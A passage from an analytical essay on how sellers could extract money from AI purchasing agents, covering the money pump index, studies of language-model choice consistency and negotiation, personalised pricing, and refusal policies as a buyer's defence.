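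A copy that suspected the seller was testing prices might still refuse an offer to protect the live agent from a higher price later, but it may be unable to tell that it is a copy. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that other parties can copy, simulate and reset, and assumes that an agent can't distinguish a good enough simulation from reality. Such an agent can't refuse $90 in the simulation and accept it in the real sale. Its owner could give it a stricter acceptance rule in advance, but the rule would also apply in the real sale.

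Answers from copies may not predict how the agent behaves in live trading, where it is responding partway through a conversation. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that two models' preferences changed little when the questions came after long software-engineering logs.

### Learning the rule without learning the valuation

The search finds the highest price the agent will accept, which may differ from its valuation. An agent that values the licence at $100 but has the $80 cap from Xie's model gives the same seven answers as an uncapped agent that values it at $80, and the two would also match at any other price.

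Researchers who estimate what language models will pay face the same ambiguity. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had models choose between options as travel assistants. They then fitted a multinomial logit model, which scores each option on its features and price and assumes that an option with a higher score is more likely to be chosen. If a sea view added 0.6 to a room's score and each extra dollar subtracted 0.02, the implied value of the view would be 0.6/0.02, or $30. Reusens and colleagues use such figures to describe the models' choices and don't treat them as the true values. *PriceBench* (2026) likewise studies the purchasing policy itself, estimating price sensitivity and willingness to pay from the bookings of 28 language models.

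An agent's acceptance rule is more useful to a seller than its valuation, because the rule determines what the seller can charge. Even a seller who learned of the capped agent's 20 per cent rule, and used it to work out that the licence was worth $100 to the agent, could not get it to pay $81. An incoherent agent may have no single valuation, but it still has an acceptance rule that the seller can map.

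## How inconsistent measured choices are and what that is worth

How much a seller can gain from a buyer's inconsistency depends on its size, which economists have measured in money for ordinary shoppers. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a "money pump index", the share of a buyer's spending that a trader could take by exploiting conflicting purchases. Researchers have since also tested language models for consistency, though many of those tests involve no prices.

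### Turning conflicting purchases into a percentage

The index can be calculated from a record of what somebody bought and what the alternatives cost. A buyer who pays $11 for one basket of goods when another costs $8 seems to value the first basket at least $3 more than the second. Purchases conflict when such inferences form a cycle, for example when another purchase implies that the same buyer values the second basket more than the first. The buyer has then violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which wouldn't happen if they always maximised the same utility function.

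*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. The table shows the prices as dollars and the basket bought each day in bold.

| Day | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| 2 | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| 3 | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

On day 1 the buyer passed up basket 2, which was $3 cheaper, and on day 2 it passed up basket 1, which was $2 cheaper. A trader could charge $3 to swap basket 2 for basket 1 and $2 to swap back, making $5. The buyer spent $20 on the two baskets, so the index for this cycle is 5/20, or 25 per cent. In general, if the buyer chose basket *x*ₖ at prices *p*ₖ, the index for a cycle is

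Σ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first.

Baskets 2 and 3 form another cycle, with an index of 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. All three baskets together form a cycle with an index of 7/35, or 20 per cent. Baskets 1 and 3 don't conflict, because basket 3 cost more than the buyer spent on day 1. The usual score for a buyer is the average over the cycles, which is 19.2 per cent for these three.

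A trader couldn't collect on all three cycles, because they share purchases. Lanier and colleagues calculate the most that anyone could make by reordering a buyer's purchases, and their method gives $7 here.

### What the grocery data show

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index from the checkout records of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. The records ran from June 1991 to June 1993, and the economists combined each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 households violated the axiom. The average index was about 6 per cent, which they put at $12.80 for a household with the average food bill of $213 a month.

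That 6 per cent applies only to spending within the violating cycles. The median number of these per household was three, out of 95,225 possible cycles of up to four periods. If a household had three cycles of two periods each, with no period in common, a trader could have made about $77, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly $5,500 the household spent on food over two years.

A trader, however, would look for a household's most profitable cycle rather than its average one. Kader reports that the violating households' highest single-cycle index averaged 9.4 per cent and reached 40 per cent for one household.

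### Averaging over too many cycles

With 26 periods, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, far too many to check one by one, so Echenique and colleagues stopped at cycles of four periods. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that calculating the exact average is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every data set unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Kader avoids the problem by sampling. The procedure puts a household's purchases in a random order and makes a cycle from every unbroken run of two or more purchases by joining its ends. It also makes a cycle from every pair of purchases that aren't next to each other. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the runs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–2–3 and the extra pair 1–3. With 26 periods, each random order gives 625 cycles, and a computer can quickly check which of them violate the axiom.

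Short cycles appear too often in such a sample. Every pair appears in every order, but a particular cycle of three periods appears in fewer than one order in 200. Kader knows these frequencies exactly and can therefore weight each cycle by the inverse of its frequency. As the number of random orders grows, the weighted average approaches the true average.

Sampling about 1,200 random orders per household was usually enough. The resulting average was 6.07 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent when Kader counted only cycles of up to four periods. The sampling works well here because most violations involve two or three periods. If a household's only violations were in very long cycles, sampling random orders would seldom detect them.

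The average is hard to calculate, but that doesn't protect the shopper. A trader wants the best cycle, and Smeulders and colleagues adapted a fast algorithm to find it.

### Why the money stayed where it was

No trader actually extracted money from these households. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and the trade would have been awkward in practice. To profit from a conflict between a household's choices in two periods, the trader would have had to know both purchases in advance, buy each basket in the period when the household wasn't buying it, and store one of them for weeks.

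Selling swaps would avoid the storage, but it works only if the household holds both preferences at once. If its tastes changed between the two periods, it might have paid $3 to swap to basket 1 in the first period and $2 to swap to basket 2 in the second, but each swap would have been worth its price at the time. The purchase record looks the same whether the household held both preferences at once or changed its tastes.

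Echenique and colleagues tested for one such change using ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. If seasonal tastes caused the violations, the index should be higher for summer and winter than for winter and spring. It was 1.5 per cent for summer and winter and 2.2 per cent for winter and spring, so they found no sign of a seasonal effect.

Errors in the data can also look like inconsistency. The economists used shelf prices, but some shoppers had coupons and paid less. When the economists assumed price errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, such errors could explain every violation. Their test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only 5 per cent of the violations were statistically significant.

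A shopper's consistency score in one setting may be a poor guide to how consistently they choose in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) matched the supermarket records of 1,055 shoppers in southern China with 22 investment choices the same people made in an experiment. The two consistency scores were uncorrelated. Supermarket choices were more random, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and promotions. A consistency test of a purchasing agent might be just as specific to the task.

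### Prices that language models give for other people

Ford and colleagues tested six language models for inconsistency in the dollar prices they gave for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They described a person and their preferences in a sentence or two, such as a traveller who cares mostly about a low fare. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The models were therefore judging somebody else's valuation, not making choices of their own.

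For each description, the researchers found the set of dollar values that best fit a model's average answers, then measured the remaining gap. The first three columns of figures below give the typical gap as a percentage of the listed price. The last two cover 48 comparisons per model between a stated swap price and the swap price implied by two single-item answers. "Mismatch" counts differences too large to explain by random variation in the answers, and "reversal" counts cases where the preferred offer clearly differed between the two methods.

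| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Mismatch | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

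No model's choices fit a single set of values in every case. Each model was tested on nine combinations of subject and description, and a joint test rejected consistency in all nine for five of the models and in four of the nine for Qwen. Qwen's lower rejection rates don't show that it was the most consistent, since it also had the largest misses for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a mismatch harder to establish.

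The design partly explains the hotel figures. The hotel questions concerned only three kinds of room, so three dollar values had to account for 23 average answers. For flights, 19 values had to account for 38 answers, which makes a good fit much easier. Ford and colleagues warn against treating the hotel and flight results as a controlled comparison. Even so, a typical error of $104 or more is large for hotel prices averaging about $550.

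They also compared the price of a direct swap with the total price of reaching the same item in two steps. The two prices differed significantly in 6 to 69 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In a small extra test with four routes, they divided one change, such as a larger apartment, into up to 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct price and the total rose from 8 per cent of the listed price with two steps to 36 per cent with 16. All six models had larger gaps with eight or 16 steps than with two.

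Nobody traded on these answers, but an agent that used them to decide which offers to accept could overpay. If it put too high a price on upgrading from a standard room to a luxury one, a hotel could sell it the standard room and then the upgrade, like the seller who earlier got $115 for a $100 licence. If it put too low a price on the upgrade, the hotel would sell it the luxury room directly and gain nothing from the inconsistency.

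To run a money pump, the hotel would also need the agent to give back the luxury room for less than the agent had paid in total. Each comparison priced a swap in only one direction, so the results don't show whether a model would do that.

### Choices that language models make themselves

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied models' own choices, without prices. They asked seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

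The results included cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Random variation could produce some cycles even in a model with a single ranking, so Chawla and colleagues tested for this. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this condition, then simulated the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce.

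The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for every model and task, even when the prompt wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The difference was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B choosing whom to sacrifice, but only 0.02 points, which hardly matters in practice, for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing city populations.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. This can produce cycles, just as majority voting can in a committee whose members each have a consistent ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have one ranking that puts Denver third among the 50 cities by population and another that puts it 41st. A mixture of rankings generally predicted held-out choices as well as a single ranking did, and often better.

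The explanation is probably incomplete. For Gemma 4 31B, the mixture method found only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet the model's choices on those tasks failed the test for a single noisy ranking. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings.

We can't put a dollar figure on these cycles, because a model that prefers one joke to another may not pay for it. The factual tasks are closer to something a trader could use. If an agent ranks city A as larger than B, B as larger than C, and C as larger than A, at most two of those claims can be true. If it paid 70 cents for each of three tickets, one per claim, that pay $1 if the claim is true, it would spend $2.10 and get back at most $2. But picking A over B in 70 per cent of trials doesn't mean a model would pay 70 cents for that ticket.

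### Whether coherence grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about coherence. They asked 23 models which of two hypothetical outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The answers were again the models' own stated preferences. The researchers compared each model's consistency with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test they used as a measure of scale.

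Models with higher scores had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. The largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent of random sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that choosing by coin toss would produce. A single utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. The larger models valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

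These results are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues for several reasons. The 500 outcomes differed widely, so many of the choices were probably easy, whereas choices among 50 jokes or 50 pedestrians are more often close. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how often cycles occur, while Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition. A model that picked A over C only 75 per cent of the time in the earlier example would fail it, even though its usual choices form no cycle. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models, none above 35 billion parameters.

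One objection to fitting a single utility function is that it treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. A good fit shows that one ranking predicts most choices, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors are random.

Their own data only partly support the claim about scale. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, had the largest excess on jokes, moral dilemmas and city populations, and Gemma 4 31B did better than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. But Qwen 3.6 35B had about twice the excess of Qwen 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas. Since the larger model in each pair is also newer, the comparisons can't separate the effect of size from the effect of changes in training.

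How a model is run also affects how consistent its choices are. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four conditions for having an expected-utility function. This was a different experiment from the one by Mazeika and colleagues. Across families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the conditions more often than models that did not, which suggests that an owner could make an agent more consistent by letting it reason for longer. Instructions to act out an emotion made the models slightly less consistent.

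A low rate of cycles is also weaker protection than it sounds. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a model with cycles in 0.5 per cent of them would have about 100,000 cycles. A trader needs only one cycle whose outcomes it can buy and sell. However, many of these cycles probably involve outcomes the agent values almost equally. The agent would pay very little to swap them, so trading costs might use up the profit.

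Even an agent whose average choices fit a utility function perfectly could lose money if its individual choices vary. Suppose a purchasing agent values two licences equally on average, but its estimates change each time it considers an offer. One time in five, it will pay $2 to swap licence A for B, and it is equally likely to pay $2 to swap B for A. A trader who keeps repeating the offers will need ten on average to complete both swaps, which leaves the agent with its original licence and $4 less.

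The pump works because the agent treats each offer as new. If the agent remembered that it had just paid to make the opposite swap, or considered only a few offers a day, the trader would earn little or nothing. So the premise that incoherence adds little to what an informed seller can take depends on both how consistent the live agent's choices are on average and how many offers it will consider.

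## What sellers have gained from knowing what buyers will pay

No company appears to have published the results of charging real customers exactly what each would pay. The nearest field evidence comes from companies that estimate how different customers respond to prices. Experiments in which language models haggle provide evidence of what a seller can learn during a sale, and one measures how much a seller gains from knowing the most a buyer will pay.

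### A job site that set a price for each customer

ZipRecruiter is a website that charges employers a monthly fee to advertise jobs. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra describe two experiments with the site's prices. In 2015 the site was charging small firms $99 a month. In the first experiment, each new customer filled in a form about their firm and the job they wanted to advertise, and the site then quoted them one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random.

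Because the prices were set at random, Dubé and Misra could treat price as the cause of differences in how often similar firms subscribed. They fitted a statistical model that used a firm's answers on the form to estimate its chance of subscribing at any price. Each firm's personalised price was the one with the highest expected profit.

A second experiment tested personalised prices on new customers, and the results supported the model's predictions. Dubé and Misra estimate that the best single price would have raised profit by 55 per cent over the $99 price, because $99 was too low. Personalised prices would have raised it by a further 19 per cent. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices would have reduced the customers' total surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of customers would have paid less.

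Customers can lose as a group while most pay less, because a few large increases can outweigh many small cuts. Suppose ten firms subscribe at $300. If the site lowers the price to $250 for six of them and raises it to $450 for the other four, and all ten still subscribe, the six save a total of $300 and the four pay a total of $600 more.

Dubé and Misra classify this as an extreme form of third-degree price discrimination. The seller could predict how firms that gave the same answers tended to respond, but not what any one firm would pay. Two firms that filled in the form identically got the same quote, even if one valued the service at $150 and the other at $400. At a price of $250, the first would go without and the second would keep $150 of surplus. Customers lost 23 per cent of their surplus, and not all of it, because the seller did not know each firm's valuation. A seller who could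 query a copy of each firm's purchasing agent would not have to rely on the average behaviour of similar firms.

### Haggling between language models

A seller can also learn about a buyer by haggling. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, interpret bargaining as first-degree price discrimination through a series of offers. They had five language models released in 2025 negotiate over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum were kept secret from the other side. The seller posted the first price, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. Both could send messages and look up past market prices.

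Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In two-thirds of them the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. The table shows how much of the available surplus each model took when these negotiations ended in a deal.

| Model | Share taken as buyer | Share taken as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
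| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Across the five models, sellers took an average of about 63 per cent of the surplus and buyers 37 per cent. Sellers may have benefited from naming the first price. The most successful seller, o3, opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made large concessions and reached a deal in 95.6 per cent of the negotiations where one was possible.

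The weakest buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also conceded fastest. In each round it gave up on average 67 per cent of the distance between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47 per cent for o3. At these rates, if both had a limit of $100 and opened at $60, Flash's next two offers would be about $87 and $96, and o3's about $79 and $89. Conceding quickly didn't even help Flash close deals, since its deal rate of 86.4 per cent was the lowest of any buyer.

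Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals its willingness to pay. A steady pattern of concessions can reveal it too, even if the concessions are small. If a buyer always gives up the same fraction of the remaining distance, a seller can calculate its limit from three offers. Let the first increase be *a* and the second *b*. The limit is then the first offer plus

*a*²/(*a* − *b*).

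For Flash's offers, *a* is $26.80 and *b* is about $8.84, so the formula adds $40 to the opening $60 and gives exactly $100. It also gives $100 for o3's slower concessions. Real offers are less regular, but a buyer that concedes by a fixed rule could reveal its limit without offering to pay it.

The tournament doesn't show that the sellers worked out the buyers' limits. As a seller, o3 took 88.4 per cent of the surplus from Flash but only 67.7 per cent from another instance of itself. A seller that knew neither buyer's limit could get a similar result by asking for a high price and waiting, because the buyer that gives in sooner pays more. The best models also took similar shares of the surplus on cheap and expensive goods. Bergemann and colleagues see this as a sign of effective price discrimination, but a seller could also get similar shares by scaling its offers to the market prices that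 both sides could look up.

Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Matthew Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. That result, too, could reflect sellers learning buyers' valuations or some buyers holding out longer.

### Haggling when the seller knows almost everything

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu study a seller that starts out knowing much more. A buyer that will resell goods at $60 each negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a seller that can make the goods for $30 each. Both know the cost, the resale price and how much each side loses by waiting. Only the buyer knows whether its expected demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely.

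Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and either could start. When a model negotiated with itself, the seller took on average 60 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 30 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models, although it lacked only one fact about the buyer's position. This fits Varian's point that a seller needs a way to make an offer final, because the buyer could reply with another offer.

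Liang and Xu's instructions gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a round's delay. At 0.9 the agent loses a tenth of the value each round, and at 0.4 it loses three-fifths. These factors accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. An owner can choose the factor in an agent's instructions, regardless of how much the owner really loses by waiting.

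How long the models took to agree revealed little about the buyer's demand. In the theoretical benchmark that Liang and Xu use, a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's first offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, so the seller learns which type it faces. The models took an average of 2.88 rounds with high demand and 3.08 with low demand, a difference too small for a seller to rely on.

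More capable models were not always better at claiming surplus. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, reduced the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. But the most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when selling to the leading models of the other two companies. Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

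In both studies, some agents also broke their own limits, although the theory of full extraction assumes that a buyer rejects any deal worse than its outside option. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. In the tournament, when no mutually beneficial deal existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own limit 11.5 per cent of the time. A trading partner can therefore take more than the whole surplus from an agent that doesn't check the final terms against its limit.

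### What an exact limit is worth

The ideal test would have a seller make the same sales to the same language-model buyers twice, telling the seller the buyer's limit only the second time and changing nothing else. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is part of TERMS-Bench, a test of negotiating agents from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

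In TERMS-Bench, a language model bargains over one price with a simulated opponent for up to ten rounds, playing the buyer half the time and the seller the other half. The opponent has a secret limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules turn these into offers and responses, and a separate language model only puts them into words. The opponent never accepts an offer beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is better or the deadline is closer.

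Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,800 negotiations each. With failed negotiations counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 took 69 per cent of the available surplus and GPT-4o-mini took 19 per cent. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7.

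The models learned little about their opponents from the bargaining. After each round, they reported what they believed about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. For the leading models, the combined error of these estimates stayed level or grew over ten rounds. Better estimates didn't reliably help either. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities an ideal reasoner would have inferred from the offers and messages, it closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its usual result and a near-optimal strategy's.

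Telling a model the limit itself had a much larger effect, at least for GPT-5. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of information about the opponent. The table shows the average share of surplus each model took when the opponent sent prices but no messages. Failed negotiations again count as zero.

| What the model knew about its opponent | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
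|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what it saw in the bargaining | 56% | 20% |
| Its rules of behaviour, urgency and stance | 64% | 15% |
| All of that and its exact limit | 97% | 18% |

Knowing the opponent's limit raised GPT-5's share by 33 percentage points, about four times the gain from all the other information combined. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing, although its reports showed that it knew the limit. It still missed many possible deals and took less than a third of the surplus in those it made. A real seller wouldn't depend on a language model's bargaining skill, because an ordinary program could set the price slightly below a known limit.

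These results combine the two roles, so they don't show what a seller alone would gain. The simulated opponent was also easy to exploit. It never held out on the suspicion that the other side knew its limit, and it might accept an offer that left it almost nothing. People and language models might refuse such an offer. GPT-5's gain is therefore better evidence about buyers that follow a fixed acceptance rule than about buyers in general.

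### Comparing the two losses

The bargaining studies measure a share of the surplus, while the money pump index measures a share of the buyer's spending, so the same amount of money can be a large share of one and a small share of the other. If a buyer values a good at $100 and the seller can supply it for $90, a $5 price increase takes half of the $10 surplus but adds only about 5 per cent to the buyer's spending.

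To convert a rise in the seller's share of the surplus into a share of the buyer's spending, we need to know the surplus and the original price. If the seller's share rises from *s* to *t*, the price rises by (*t* − *s*)(*v* − *c*), where *v* is the buyer's valuation and *c* is the seller's cost. Dividing that by the original price, *c* + *s*(*v* − *c*), gives the increase as a share of original spending.

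Across both roles, GPT-5 took 64.2 per cent of the surplus in completed deals before it knew the other side's limit and 96.9 per cent afterwards. If a seller did as well with the software licence, which has a valuation of $100 and a cost of $40, the price would rise from $78.52 to $98.14, an increase of $19.62, or 25 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues' average index of about 6 per cent is a share of the spending on purchases that conflict. As a share of all a household's food spending, the rough estimate was 1.4 per cent. The table shows how many rounds the money pump would need to overtake the seller's gain from knowing what the buyer will pay, assuming that a trader could collect either amount in every round at no cost and that the agent never learned from the previous round. The third row uses the limits from one of Zhang and colleagues' sample negotiations, in which the buyer would pay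 up to 82.6 and the seller would accept as little as 49.6.

| Source of the seller's gain | Gain as share of spending | Rounds needed at 6% | Rounds needed at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter's personalised prices | 19% | 4 | 14 |
| Licence worth $100 that costs $40 | 25% | 5 | 18 |
| Sample negotiation with limits of 82.6 and 49.6 | 15% | 3 | 11 |
| Good worth $100 that costs $90 | 3.4% | 1 | 3 |

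The 19 per cent figure for ZipRecruiter is based on the assumption that an extra subscriber costs the site nothing to serve, so that profit and revenue rise by the same percentage. Part of the gain comes from firms that wouldn't have subscribed at the single price, and that part isn't a loss to them.

In a single round, a seller gains more from knowing what a buyer will pay than from exploiting a typical inconsistency, unless the seller's margin is thin. A few repetitions reverse this. For example, two licences at $78.52 each cost $157.04. Knowing the agent's limit for both adds $39.24, while a money pump at 6 per cent takes $9.42 per round and overtakes that amount in the fifth round, with a total of $47.11.

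These calculations assume that a software buyer is as inconsistent as the grocery shoppers were, but a purchasing agent might be more or less consistent. The calculations also ignore trading costs, which can make a pump unprofitable without removing the gain from knowing a buyer's limit. At $5 a swap, for example, a round of two swaps would cost the trader $10 to collect $9.42.

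## How a refusal policy and competing sellers protect a known buyer

The most a seller can charge an agent depends on which offers the agent accepts, which its owner can decide in advance. Suppose the licence buyer, which values the licence at $100, refuses every price above $50. A seller who queries copies of the agent will find only this limit, as with the earlier $80 cap, and will charge $50. The licence costs the seller $40, so the seller makes $10 and the agent keeps $50 of the $60 surplus.

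Premise 4 of the case against coherence was that coherence gives no defence to an agent whose valuations are known. A refusal policy is a defence, so the premise depends on whether an agent must be coherent to use one.

### Choosing the limit

A lower limit leaves the agent more from each purchase but rules out more sellers. Suppose the agent values a good at 100, and sellers' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The owner has to set the limit *t* before knowing which seller the agent will meet. A seller who has mapped the agent charges exactly *t* if the good costs less than that to supply, and otherwise doesn't sell. The agent therefore buys with probability *t*/100 and gains 100 − *t* when it does, for an average gain of

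*t*(100 − *t*)/100.

The agent's average gain is highest, at 25, when its limit is *t* = 50. The table compares other limits, including that of an agent that accepts any price up to its valuation.

| Limit | Agent's gain | Seller's profit | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 2 | 32 |

At a limit of 50, the agent misses the half of possible trades in which the seller's cost is above 50. These trades would have created a gain of 25 each on average, or 12.5 averaged over all sellers. The agent loses nothing by missing them, because a seller who knew the agent would pay up to 100 would have kept the whole gain.

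The same formula gave the profit of a seller who had to set one price without knowing buyers' valuations, just as the agent here sets a price without knowing the seller's cost. An owner who knows more about costs can set a better limit. For example, if costs are spread evenly between $30 and $50, the best limit is $50, which never loses a sale and leaves the agent $50.

### Making a refusal believable

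The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such policies in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer can announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

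Schelling noticed a weakness in this scheme. The seller can offer the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if that person refuses. That person has a reason to accept, since they would collect nothing if the sale went through at $16,000. If the buyer bet with many people, the seller would find it harder to buy them off.

Instructions to a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for several months. If the seller doesn't know about the instructions, the buyer gives up its flexibility without any benefit.

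Offline copies could provide that knowledge. A seller who offers to sell at $51 to a thousand reset copies and gets a thousand refusals has good evidence that arguing with the live agent is pointless. Mapping exposes an agent that accepts any price up to its valuation, but it makes a refusal policy more believable. But it doesn't show what the owner will do. If the owner can raise the limit after a failed sale, the seller can turn down $50 and wait.

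The agent must also keep refusing even when accepting would leave it better off. If the seller makes a final offer of $60, an agent with a valuation of $100 gains $40 by accepting and nothing by refusing. An agent that chooses the better option at that moment will accept, and a seller who has mapped its preferences will know this.

Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money and decides only after seeing the offer should accept even one cent, so the proposer can keep nearly everything. People in experiments often refuse small shares, and a proposer who expects this has a reason to offer more. If the sum is $100, a responder known to refuse anything under $50 could expect $50 from a proposer who wants the other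 $50.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses a related game in which a responder can approve or reject a policy from a set of possible policies. When the set is large, she gets close to nothing in equilibrium. She can do much better if she can commit in advance to which policies she will approve and how often she will approve when uninformed.

### What the Pacman result assumes about buyers

Even when a seller can keep changing the price, its power to take everything depends on how readily buyers accept. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered a monopolist selling a durable good, which each customer buys only once. After selling to the buyers with high valuations, the monopolist will want to cut the price to reach the others. Buyers who foresee this will wait, so the monopolist may have to start with a low price. In the standard version of this argument, known as the Coase conjecture,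 the opening price approaches the lowest valuation among the buyers as the time between offers shrinks to zero.

That version assumes so many buyers that no single purchase matters. In *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989) showed that the conjecture can fail when the number of buyers is finite. Suppose a licence costs nothing to supply and the seller knows that three firms value it at $100, $70 and $50. The seller charges $100 until the first firm buys, then $70, then $50. If offers follow one another quickly, the seller collects nearly the full $220. Economists call this the Pacman strategy because the seller eats its way down the demand curve.

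In the other half of this equilibrium, every firm buys as soon as the price is no higher than its valuation. EconPort, an online economics resource, explains that accepting is a best response because no buyer can gain anything against a Pacman seller. But a firm charged its full valuation gains nothing by accepting, so it loses nothing by refusing.

Suppose the first firm has bound itself to pay no more than $50. A seller who won't cut the price until this firm pays $100 will never sell to anyone. A seller who knows about the limit does better by charging the second firm $70 and the first and third firms $50 each, for a total of $170. The first firm keeps the other $50.

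Buyers can sometimes keep part of the gain without binding themselves. Montez (2013), in *Inefficient Sales Delays by a Durable-Good Monopoly*, studies a market where everybody knows every valuation and there are two high-valuation buyers and several low-valuation ones. Suppose the high valuation is $100 and the low one $20, both after subtracting the seller's cost.

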